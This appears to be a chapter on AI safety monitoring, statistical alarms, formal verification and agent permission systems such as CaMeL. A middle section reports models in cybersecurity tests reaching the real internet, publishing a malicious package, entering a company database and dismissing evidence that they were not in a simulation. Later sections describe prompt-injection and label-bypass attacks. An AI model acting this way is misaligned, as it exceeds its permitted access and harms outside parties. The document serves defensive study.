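In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a tight turn. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor shouted over the radio three times. Auto GCAS took over around the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

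Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, perhaps because it is older. The count also depends on what qualifies as a save. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing* describes three F-22 incidents that the Air Force's safety centre counts as saves, but Lockheed Martin counts only one of them. In one of the disputed cases, the system only sounded a warning and the pilot pulled up.

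Even the lower numbers are good evidence that the design works, because an unconscious pilot in a steep dive has no other way to recover. But the numbers don't show how often the system failed to act. They also come from a setting where engineers know the physics and have a map of the ground, so the assumptions are easier to check than most assumptions about a chatbot's users.

False alarms were a main concern in the design. The developers ranked the requirements as do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions, in that order. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. To find out what counts as unnecessary, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From these flights they set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the point at which a recovery would scrape the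 ground. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so the system is not a nuisance if it intervenes later than that.

The monitor's inputs need checking too. If the navigation unit failed and reported the wrong direction as up, the fallback could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore checks the units it depends on and does nothing if one of them has failed.

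A fatal F-16 crash in Michigan in December 2020 shows how the situation an alarm should detect can stop it from working. The aircraft had no Auto GCAS, only an older function that warns the pilot. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) found that the pilot had become disoriented at night in cloud. The older function used a radar altimeter on the underside of the aircraft, which cannot measure height in a steep dive or bank. The aircraft was outside the altimeter's working range throughout the dive, so the function would not have warned the pilot.

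The investigators also calculated how quickly the chance to recover disappeared. At 7,500 feet above sea level, in a 45-degree dive, an immediate pull at seven times the force of gravity (7 g) would have brought the aircraft out of the dive in about 2,000 feet of altitude. In the reconstructed flight, the aircraft pulled at most 4 g, which would have required 3,500 to 4,000 feet from the same point. The dive then steepened to about 90 degrees.

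### What a monitor can detect

Some requirements are impossible to monitor, however good the sensors. Alpern and Schneider explained why in *Defining Liveness* (1985) by dividing requirements into safety and liveness properties.

A safety property, such as "the lift doors never open between floors", is one whose every violation shows up at a definite point in a run, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. A liveness property is one that any unfinished run can still satisfy, such as "the lift eventually answers every call". The lift may still come after an hour's wait, so no monitor can report that the property is false. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of single runs is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

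Engineers often replace a liveness property with a deadline. "The lift answers every call within five minutes" is a safety property, because a violation shows up when the five minutes are over.

The same distinction applies to assumptions about the environment. A monitor can detect when more than k of the last m measurements are missing, but it cannot refute the assumption that people will keep opening a door, because they could still open it later.

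Detecting a violation is easier than preventing one. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that watch a single run and stop the program just before a forbidden step, and proves that they can enforce only safety properties. One example is the rule that a program may send nothing over the network after reading a private file. The monitor has to remember only whether the program has read the file, and it stops the program at the first attempt to send afterwards.

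Stopping the system cannot enforce every safety property. A monitor can detect that a lift is about to miss the five-minute deadline, but stopping the lift would not keep it from being late. An aircraft in flight cannot safely stop either, which is why Simplex substitutes another command.

Other requirements concern several runs at once. Clarkson and Schneider called these hyperproperties in a 2010 paper of that name. Suppose a program approves or refuses requests, and its answer must not depend on the applicant's secret medical record. In one run, it approves a healthy applicant. In a second run, identical except that the applicant has diabetes, it refuses. Neither run shows the violation by itself, so a monitor that watches only one run cannot find it. A tester can find it by running two copies of the program with only the record changed.

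An average-case guarantee has the same difficulty. One wrong answer is compatible with an accuracy of 99%, and so are ten in a row if enough right answers follow. Monitoring the guarantee therefore takes evidence from many inputs, and that evidence can only change how likely a violation seems.

### Statistical alarms

Running an ordinary statistical test for change every day makes at least one false alarm increasingly likely over time. If each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one over 100 independent days with no change is 63%.

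A test martingale avoids this problem. It behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets, at fair odds, that the data have changed. If they have not, the bets gain nothing on average, and the chance that the gambler's money reaches 1/δ is at most δ, however long the game goes on. If the chance were higher, the gambler could profit on average by stopping at 1/δ, which is impossible in a fair game. This is Ville's inequality.

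For example, a company scores how unusual each input is and finds that 10% of the reference inputs score above some level. Call these unusual. The monitor triples its money after each unusual input and multiplies it by 7/9 after each ordinary one. Without a change, the average factor is

0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1,

so the game is fair. An alarm at 100 units has at most a 1% chance of ever being false. If the share of unusual inputs rises to 30%, the money grows by about 17% per input at the typical rate, and it reaches 100 after about 30 inputs.

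This works well if the change comes at the start. If the gambler first bets on 1,000 ordinary inputs, the money typically shrinks to about 10^−51 units, and it then takes about 790 changed inputs to reach 100. One remedy is to restore the money to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The monitor then reacts quickly whenever the change comes, but the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is no longer limited. The frequency of false alarms is still limited, because the average number of inputs before one is at least the alarm level.

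| Monitor | Limit on false alarms | Inputs needed if the change comes at the start | Inputs needed after 1,000 unchanged inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm at 100, no restoring | At most a 1% chance of ever having one | About 30 | About 790 |
| Alarm at 1,000,000, with restoring | On average, at least a million inputs before one | About 90 | About 90 |

The limit on false alarms does not guarantee detection. A monitor that never bets keeps its 1 unit forever and never raises an alarm, so it meets the limit without detecting anything. Adaptive conformal inference has a similar weakness, since useless prediction sets can satisfy its guarantee.

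The company can monitor for change without knowing the reference distribution exactly. A conformal test martingale ranks each new input by how unusual it is compared with all the earlier ones. If the order of the inputs carries no information, every rank is equally likely, so the monitor can test for change by betting that some ranks will come up more often than others. It detects only changes in the data, so a problem present from the first input will not trigger it.

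### Harmless changes and missing answers

Many changes in the inputs are harmless. A hospital's new scanner may produce brighter images that the classifier handles just as accurately as the old ones. The monitor above would still raise an alarm, and after a few needless alarms the staff may ignore it, as pilots would with Auto GCAS.

If the right answers become known, the monitor can bet on wrong answers instead of unusual inputs. With the same factors, the money does not grow on average as long as the error rate is at most 10%. An alarm then means the error rate has probably risen above the promised 10%, whatever the inputs look like.

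Podkopaev and Ramdas developed this idea in *Tracking the Risk of a Deployed Model and Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2022). They calculate an upper limit on the model's error rate in the original data and a lower limit on its error rate in use. These limits are designed to hold at all times at once, so checking them after every answer does not add false alarms. The monitor raises an alarm when

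lower limit in use > upper limit in the original data + tolerance.

If the original error rate is at most 5.5% and the user can tolerate 2 percentage points more, the alarm goes off only when the data show that the error rate exceeds 7.5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on image classifiers with artificially corrupted pictures. It also works when only some of the correct answers become known, or when they arrive late in batches.

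Late or missing answers still delay the alarm. If a person checks one answer in 50, a change that takes 30 checked answers to detect takes 1,500 inputs. If a bank learns only after a year whether a borrower repays, its alarm will be about a year late, however good the statistics are. The bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so the monitor can miss a rise in wrong refusals entirely. *Science of Safe AI* names this lack of right answers during operation as a limit on runtime monitoring.

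Monitoring the inputs alone does not solve the problem, because unlabelled inputs cannot show that the right answers have changed.

More recently, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) try to combine the two kinds of alarm in *WATCH*, using weighted conformal martingales. When the mix of inputs changes mildly, the method gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones, so that the change does not cause an alarm. It is designed to raise an alarm when the right answers change, or when the inputs become so different that no past cases resemble them, and to indicate which of the two has happened. This seems more useful than an alarm for any change. But the weights are usually estimates, so the limit on false alarms is only as reliable as they are. Detecting a change in the right answers also still requires knowing the right answers for new cases.

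Statistical alarms also trigger only after several failures. They suit a classifier when each mistake does little harm, but they don't protect against an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

### An assumption that nobody monitored

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic ran the models without their usual safeguards against hacking, as is normal in such tests. The safety argument was that a model can attack only practice machines as long as the test environment has no internet connection.

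The prompts stated that there was no such connection, but a misconfiguration had left one open. No check stopped the runs when the assumption turned out to be false, and each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 reached the internet at about its 30th action. Over about the next 1,400 actions, it tried many email providers, looked for a phone number, and finally published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed the package. One of them, a security company's scanner, leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter the company's live database.

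"No machine in the test environment connects to an outside address" is a safety property. A program at the edge of the network can check it for every connection, without statistics or known correct answers. The fallback is also simple: block the connection and end the run. In the Mythos 5 incident, this check would have raised an alarm well over a thousand actions before the model published the package. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

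The check has to cover the whole environment for the whole run. Mythos 5 reached the internet with login details it found during the exercise, so a single test from the model's own machine before the start might have found no connection. A monitor on that machine could also miss traffic that another machine passes on.

Monitoring for outgoing connections would not have caught a related incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model then took unauthorised actions. Because the access was deliberate, an outgoing connection broke no assumption. The testers would have needed a rule about which systems the model may contact and what it may do to them, which is the purpose of tool-permission systems.

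A network check would not have changed the models' behaviour either, so the same tendency would have remained in the next environment with a gap in it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 explained away evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers showed the outputs from the incident one at a time to other instances of the model, they judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgement in about 1% of its actions. In a simulated repeat of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and the newer Mythos 5.1 did so in 33%. These rates may overstate the danger, because another AI was trying to provoke such behaviour.

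Anthropic also tested whether its existing monitors would have caught the first three incidents. One monitor, which uses a language model to read transcripts after the event, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Removing the reasoning had the opposite effect for an internal model, whose incident the monitor had caught only because the model identified the harm in its written reasoning. Hiding the reasoning is therefore not a general remedy, but a monitor can also count outgoing connections, which does not depend on what the model writes.

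Another monitor, Claude Code's auto mode, reviews each action before it happens. It would have blocked 66% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident and 55% in the Claude Opus 4.7 incident, but only 7% in the internal model's incident. Anthropic thinks the last figure may be low because the monitor's instructions allow normal capture-the-flag activity. A stricter set of classifiers would have blocked all three incidents, but nobody uses it for these tests because it would block the tests too.

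The first search for such incidents covered 141,006 test runs and found three. It missed some other runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found the fourth incident in August 2026, seven months after it happened. By then, it could do nothing for the people affected except tell them.

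## Proving safety against a model of the world

A program can check every network connection because a connection is an event inside the computer system. But many of the rules people care about concern what happens afterwards. The rule that a dosing pump never receives a command above 10 concerns only the system's outputs, whereas proving that nobody drinks unsafe water requires a description of the pipes, the chemicals and the people who drink from the taps.

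In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose making that description an explicit part of the guarantee. Their approach uses a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which sets out the acceptable effects. A verifier then proves or bounds how well the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. The system can remain a black box. In the strictest version, which supporters call a gatekeeper, each output takes effect only after the verifier approves it.

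### From an input distribution to a world model

In the formal definition, the world model is a function m. For a state of the world s and an action a,

m(s, a) = a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state.

The specification gives each pair of a system and a world model a value from 0 to 1, such as the probability of avoiding harm. The verifier calculates or estimates this value, and the system passes if the result lies in a permitted range.

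The average-case theorems in earlier sections took the input distribution D as given. Here the inputs are the system's observations, which the world model generates from the system's past actions. The model can therefore include feedback like that in predictive policing, but someone has to model how patrols change the records. Dalrymple and colleagues also require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, which is a much larger task than listing inputs.

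### Why a set of distributions

Suppose a system proposes to reopen a valve after maintenance. Either the pipe holds or it bursts. Engineers know that the probability p of a burst is between 0.01 and 0.05, but have no reason to favour any value in between. The world model then contains every distribution

(burst: p, no burst: 1 − p), for 0.01 ≤ p ≤ 0.05.

If the specification allows a burst probability of at most 0.04, the verifier must reject the action, because the probability exceeds that limit under some distributions in the set. With a limit of 0.05, the action passes.

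A single distribution can't express this. Someone who takes the midpoint, 0.03, would approve the action because 0.03 is below the limit of 0.04. So would someone who treats all values of p as equally likely, because the average is also 0.03. Both get the same answer they would get from a long record of 3 bursts in every 100 valves.

The difference grows with repetition. Over ten valves, a probability of 0.03 gives a 26% chance of at least one burst, while the full range gives a chance between 10% and 40%. A specification that allows up to 30% therefore passes with the single probability but fails with the full range.

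Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to handle two kinds of uncertainty: Bayesian, which is expressed as probabilities, and Knightian, where no particular probability can be justified. A model can represent the second kind with a set of possible probabilities. This resembles the family of distributions in robust optimisation, except that each action in each state has its own set, and it has the same drawbacks. A range from 0 to 1 is certain to contain the true probability, but no useful safety limit can be proved for it. A narrower range may exclude the true probability. If corrosion has raised the probability of a burst to 0.08 per valve, and the range doesn't include 0.08, the chance of a burst over ten valves is 57% regardless of the limit proved for that range.

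### Proving a bound for the whole range

Longer processes have too many possible histories to check one by one. A verifier can instead check a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check.

For example, the pressure in a tank is one notch above normal. Each correction lowers it by a notch, but with a probability p between 0.01 and 0.05 the correction fails and the pressure rises by a notch instead. The job ends when the pressure is normal. At three notches above normal, the tank bursts. Give each level k the danger score

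V(k) = 19^(k − 3).

The score is 1 when the tank bursts and 1/361 at the start. After one more correction, its average is

p × 19 × V(k) + (1 − p) × V(k) / 19.

At p = 0.05 this equals V(k), and at any smaller p it is lower. So the score never rises on average, even if p changes from step to step within the range. By the argument about the gambler's money in the previous section, the probability that the score ever reaches 1 is at most its starting value, 1/361, or about 0.28%. The exact worst-case probability is 0.26%, so the certificate's bound is only slightly too high.

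Finding a suitable score for a power grid could take an enormous search, which an AI system can do. If it proposes a bad score, the check fails, so verifying the proof doesn't require trusting the system that wrote it.

### Grades of world model and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. These are their levels for world models:

| Level | World model |
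|---|---|
| 0 | None: the assumptions are implicit in the training data and the code |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret |
| 2 | A learned generator of cause-and-effect models, which people test by checking that it gives known scientific models enough weight |
| 3 | Cause-and-effect models with probabilities, fully audited by experts |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
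| 5 | None: the property holds in every possible world |

Levels 0 and 5 both have no world model, for opposite reasons. A proof that a program sorts lists correctly can hold in every possible world, unlike a proof about drinking water. At level 4, "sound" means that the simplified model allows everything that physics allows. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even a perfect model of physics doesn't settle whether a molecule is poisonous, since that depends on facts about human cells that physical laws alone do not determine.

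One system can have parts at different levels. In the braking study by Akinwande and colleagues, the learned generator of camera images is roughly at level 1, while an engineer can read and check the equations for the car's motion.

The verifier's levels run from no quantitative guarantee to a proof that a person can read:

| Level | Verifier |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1–3 | Tests: improvised, then standardised, then randomised from a template |
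| 4–5 | Automated search for failures, first from the outputs alone, then also using the system's internal states |
| 6–7 | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever; level 7 starts where trouble is most likely |
| 8 | The same, with a formula for how much remains unchecked after a finite time |
| 9 | A proved upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

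Strong guarantees need level 8 or above. This part of the proposal has advanced quickly since 2024. The proofs reported in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (Smith, 2026) are at level 9, because nobody will read all 180 million lines. Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, since people only need to understand the checker, which can be a few hundred lines long.

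Specifications have their own scale, from 0 for no specification to 7 for a complete account of everything people might want in every context. Hand-written rules for a few limited properties are at level 3.

A high grade for one component does not make up for a low grade in another. A level 9 verifier with a level 1 world model proves a property of the simulator, which may not hold in deployment.

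### Whether the problem has only moved

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software testing tool Hypothesis, supports formal verification as one method among several. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he objects that with the three-part design, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit." Someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time listing the specific dangers and asking directly why each would or wouldn't occur.

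Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. A regulator can then dispute a particular number, such as the upper limit of 0.05 for the valve. They also think a world model may be much simpler than the system it helps to check, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well. The comparison is fair for a valve or a braking car, but weaker for a city's economy, which doesn't run on a set of rules that people invented and can write down in full.

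A further reply is that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because a planner needs to predict only the consequences its plan depends on, while a safety proof has to cover every relevant way of causing harm. The planner's knowledge may also exist only as weights that nobody can audit.

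Their most practical reply is to include the model's unreliability in the result. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof covers n steps, they give the probability of meeting the specification in reality as at least

(1 − ε)^n.

With ε = 0.001, the formula gives 99% after 10 steps but only 37% after 1,000. It requires the chance of an error at each step to be at most ε, given that the model has been right so far. If ε limits only the overall error rate at each step, the safe formula is 1 − nε, which gives zero after 1,000 steps.

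Short deployments help for this reason. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest letting a system act for a limited time, then verifying it again or moving it to a safe state. They also want the model checked against observations while the system runs. Neither measure proves the value of ε, so Hatfield-Dodds is right that evidence for it has to come from outside the proof. Proving safety against a model is still worthwhile where it replaces a vague question with a quantity engineers can measure, such as how often a certain kind of pipe bursts.

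### Biology and people

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to complete sets of symbolic rules. He says guaranteed safe AI is meant to go far beyond the models that structural engineers use to estimate the forces in a bridge.

Critics and supporters have argued most about the example of DNA synthesis. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of Dalrymple's co-authors, proposed in 2023 that synthesis machines should come with proofs of safety. Hatfield-Dodds takes this to mean proving that a sequence is harmless to humans, which he thinks would require about a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

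Supporters answer with narrower claims, such as that a machine will make only sequences on an approved list. The proof then covers only the comparison of two strings of letters, and a biosafety board decides what goes on the list. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly describe a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens as an easy early target. These proofs are feasible because they contain no biology. If the board approves a dangerous sequence by mistake, the theorem will still be true when the machine makes it.

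A second answer keeps the biology but makes the model conservative. To show that a virus cannot infect people, it would be enough to show that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell. This means checking each one against every protein on the cell's surface, which is simpler than simulating a whole body. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which are designed to enter cells. It still requires a complete list of surface proteins and a reliable model of how they bind. It also covers only infection, and a sequence can code for a toxin that does harm without infecting anyone.

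Conservative models work better for people's movements than for their minds. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a person by a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for each. For example, a household robot moving at 1 m/s that can stop smoothly in half a second travels 0.25 metres while braking. If people move at up to 2 m/s, a person can cover 1 metre in that time. A robot that starts braking whenever a person is within 1.25 metres will therefore stop before they touch, whatever the person intends. A child running at 4 m/s would break the assumption, but an engineer can see that and raise the assumed maximum speed.

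The same method fails for a chatbot. If the set of behaviours includes every possible reaction, it includes a reader who misuses even the most harmless reply, so no reply can be proven safe. Justifying a smaller set requires evidence about how people respond to what they read, which nobody has in a provable form. Defenders of the approach concede that it suits chatbots poorly and recommend it for areas that science understands well, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

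Software has a version of this problem. A programmer can prove that a program resists every malformed request, but proving that it harms no other program is far harder, because one of its ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database. The world model would need to include that database and its bug.

Narrow tasks also limit how much hidden information an untrustworthy AI system can convey through its answers. If 1,024 different plans satisfy a specification, the system's choice among them can carry 10 bits. If a proof shows that only one plan is correct, the system can only give that plan or decline, so its choice can carry just one bit. Few practical tasks have a single right answer, but a gatekeeper could still limit the number of choices.

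Hatfield-Dodds doubts that a restriction to narrow tools would last. He expects machine learning to keep outperforming explicit software at many tasks, and points out that someone can turn a tool into an agent simply by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer. This objection concerns whether people will accept the restriction, so better proofs wouldn't resolve it.

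### Closing the gap or adding a layer

Supporters of formal methods disagree about how much of the gap between specification and world these methods can close. Omohundro takes the ambitious side. His proposal with Tegmark starts with simple hardware, such as sensors and processors. Proofs based on physics would show that each part meets its specification, and a part would erase its secret keys if someone tampered with it. Engineers would combine these parts into larger systems whose proofs build on those of the parts. The argument for this much effort is that a powerful AI system will look for every weakness, so it is likely to exploit any that nobody has ruled out.

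Physicists know the laws that govern ordinary matter very accurately, but they can't always calculate the consequences. Engineers usually combine theory with measurements and add a safety margin. Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot learned in a simulation that used three extra springs to represent the soft rubber of the bat. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most people, but a safety proof would need a proven limit on the approximation's error, and there was none.

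Other advocates treat proofs as one layer of defence among several, because a proof does not close the gap between the specification and the world, and attackers can use details that the model omits, such as timing. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, similarly argues that proofs cannot remove every risk but can secure the parts that people can define formally, and it ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance for that reason.

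The evidence favours the second group for now. Specialists wrote the WPA2 and seL4 proofs about systems far simpler than a society, yet both proofs left out something that later mattered. Omohundro's programme may still produce useful parts, such as tamper-resistant hardware, even if it does not close the gap between the model and the world.

### What changed at ARIA

Much of the money for this work comes from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. Its Safeguarded AI programme set out in 2024 to show that advanced AI could be useful in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and thereby to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

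Ammann's May 2026 programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, revises both the spending and the strategy. AI had progressed faster than ARIA expected, so the programme moved £18 million from fine-tuning its own models into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to finish at the end of 2027.

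The world model is still part of the plan. The new tools should still express both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, and ARIA still hopes to reach energy systems, transport and medical devices. But a gatekeeper protects only those who use it, so without an agreement, a proof about one company's system does not restrain another's. A verified software library, by contrast, protects anyone who installs it.

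As AI systems take over the search for proofs, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme therefore funds tools that help people find hidden assumptions, unusual cases and counterexamples. It also funds research on how the people affected by a system should decide which risks are acceptable. Ammann leaves open how much the approach depends on AI systems being reliable and aligned. A proof checker can reject an invalid proof from a dishonest system, but it would accept a valid proof of a specification that the system had quietly weakened.

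Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) also emphasises infrastructure. It summarises a study of whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on.

One ARIA project, Keystone, is building a verified version of the software that runs language models for their users. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains that Keystone chose this software because a failure could cut off the service or leak one customer's queries to another, and because its specification is unusually clear. A language model computes its next token as a mathematical function of its weights and the preceding tokens. The proof would still have to account for rounding and the order of operations, as Szász and colleagues showed for verified networks. It would not need a model of the reader, because it concerns whether the server computes the function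 correctly, not whether the resulting advice is harmful.

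## Specifying what an AI system may do: permissions, data flows and outputs

Most of what people want from an AI system has no ready-made specification, unlike the software that runs a language model. Somebody has to choose a property that a computer can check, then judge how closely it matches what people wanted.

### Five tests of a usable specification

| Test | Question | A specification that fails |
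|---|---|---|
| Formal terms | Can someone define every term exactly? | "Be tactful" |
| Observable facts | Can a program find out the facts that the specification refers to? | "Email only people who want to hear from us" |
| Timely violations | Does a violation show early enough to prevent the harm? | "Lend only to people who will repay" |
| Few assumptions | Does the proof need to assume little about the world? | "Nobody drinks unsafe water" |
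| Strong optimisation | If something searches hard for any way to satisfy the specification, do people still get what they wanted? | "Close every support ticket within an hour" |

The search in the last row may come from training, an attacker or the AI system itself. A specification can pass the other four tests and still be bad. For example, an agent can satisfy a specification that requires tickets to be closed on time without answering any of them.

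It is harder to specify exactly what an AI agent may do than what ordinary software may do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that provable enforcement needs a policy in a formal language and usually a fixed list of actions, such as operating system calls. Agents turn requests in ordinary language directly into low-level actions, with no intermediate layer where such a policy would naturally go.

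### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in text that an agent will read, such as an email telling it to forward the user's messages to a stranger. Language models cannot reliably tell such text from their user's instructions. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces CaMeL, a system that keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the work.

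Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design with a user who asks the agent to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

1. A "privileged" model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that gets the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter runs the program and fetches the email, without showing it to the privileged model.
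3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address.
4. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted because it came from an email. Labels record where a value came from and who may read it, and anything calculated from the value inherits them.
5. Before the email goes out, the interpreter checks a policy. If the user already trusts the address, it sends the reminder. Otherwise it can ask the user.

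An instruction hidden in the email cannot add a step to the program, which was finished before any model read the email. It could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, so CaMeL also needs the labels and the policy.

AgentDojo, a common benchmark for such defences, has 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with planted attacks. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) reports that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks with its guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The drop in task success can be much larger. When Garby, Gordon and Sands reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with GPT-5.2 in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), it succeeded in 32 of 48 runs without its policies and 18 of 48 with them.

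Fixing the program in advance reduces task success even without policies. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL lowered the success rate of agent teams on industrial maintenance tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average over five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Most failures occurred because an agent learned something partway through the task that required a step missing from its program.

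CaMeL's developers say that prompt injection is not fully solved. Users have to write and maintain the policies, and people who must approve many actions may start approving everything.

Garby and colleagues also found a way for secrets to get past the labels. Suppose a program must not reveal whether a customer's balance is high. Two variables, *tmp* and *rich*, start as true and public. If the balance is high, the program sets *tmp* to false, and CaMeL labels it secret. If *tmp* is still true, the program sets *rich* to false. For a wealthy customer the last step doesn't run, so *rich* stays true and public, and the program can email it to anyone. A planning model is unlikely to write this by accident, but a sound proof about the labels would have exposed the problem.

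The guarantee also does not carry over from single agents to teams. In an experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, three agents each ran CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, and a coordinator put a summary into its message to the third. The third agent treated the whole message as its user's instructions, including a command that an attacker had hidden in the database, and emailed the data to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by sending data and instructions through separate channels, after which no attack succeeded in 4,745 attacked runs.

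### Rules about actions and proofs about data

AgentSpec is a simpler approach, in which people write rules about single actions. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. One example from Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, amounts to this:

Before a transfer, if the recipient is not a family member, ask the user.

With such rules, a simulated household robot carried out none of the benchmark's hazardous tasks, and its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. However, Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of known risks, so the result provides little evidence about dangers that nobody has listed. A rule is also only as reliable as the code that checks its condition, here the code that decides who counts as family.

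Of the systems published in 2026, LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, has the strongest guarantee. Every value in the language carries a label. Garby and colleagues proved non-interference, which means that if two runs differ only in data an observer may not see, everything the observer sees has the same probabilities in both, leaving aside runs that never finish. The proof assistant Lean checked the proof, which covers every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code. The proof applies to the same interpreter that calls the language model.

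The test agent first tries out its program in a simulated world, so errors caused by untrusted data cannot influence the final version. The program may "endorse" certain untrusted data, which means accepting them for a sensitive action, but it must do so before reading them. With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 36 of 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with policies.

Across three models, the attack succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. This makes the defence look a little stronger than it is, because about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack require a step that the agent's program would never contain. In the remaining combinations, the attack succeeded in 2 of 423 runs. In both, the user had told the agent to pay a bill as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, the system blocks this attack but also cannot pay legitimate bills from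 files.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents TACIT, which has been tested on more tasks. TACIT uses a compiler to reject an agent's code before it runs if the code could send secret data to a file or the network. Across all four groups of AgentDojo tasks, 1 of 1,926 attacks succeeded, the same number as for CaMeL with the same two models. But AgentDojo's attacks are no longer a hard test. GPT-5.5 with no defence resisted all 949 attacks in the version for teams, so these systems matter mainly for attacks that AgentDojo does not include.

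Other work makes the enforcement itself more trustworthy. Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, uses the verified seL4 kernel to control which tools each agent can call, and successful attacks fell from 48% to 7%. Still, each of these systems permits actions that the author of its rules would not want:

| System | Rule | Unwanted action that the rule permits |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Send email only to trusted recipients | A hidden instruction changes the meeting time that the quarantined model extracts, and the agent sends the wrong time to a trusted colleague |
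| AgentSpec | Ask before a transfer to anyone outside the family | The user wants to send $100 to a son, and the agent sends $10,000 |
| AgentSpec | Stop before pouring onto anything that should not get wet | The robot pours boiling water over a houseplant |
| LLMbda | Pay from untrusted data only if the program endorsed them in advance | The agent pays the attacker who edited the bill |
| Agents on seL4 | One agent must approve a payment and another must make it | The first approves a false invoice and the second pays it |

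Permissions do well on most of the five tests. Tool calls and labels have exact definitions, and a program can check each call before it takes effect. The proof needs no model of people or physics, although it depends on the list of trusted recipients and the checking software.

Permission rules are weakest against a system that optimises strongly, because it can search the permitted actions for harmful ones. For example, a rule that only approves destinations doesn't control what an agent sends to them. Tighter rules also block useful work. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a strict list of approved payees stopped a legitimate first payment, and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 100% to 80%. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares two formal policies under the same enforcement system. Agents completed 62.5% of tasks under one and 33.2% under the other,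 so the choice of policy can matter as much as how well it is enforced.

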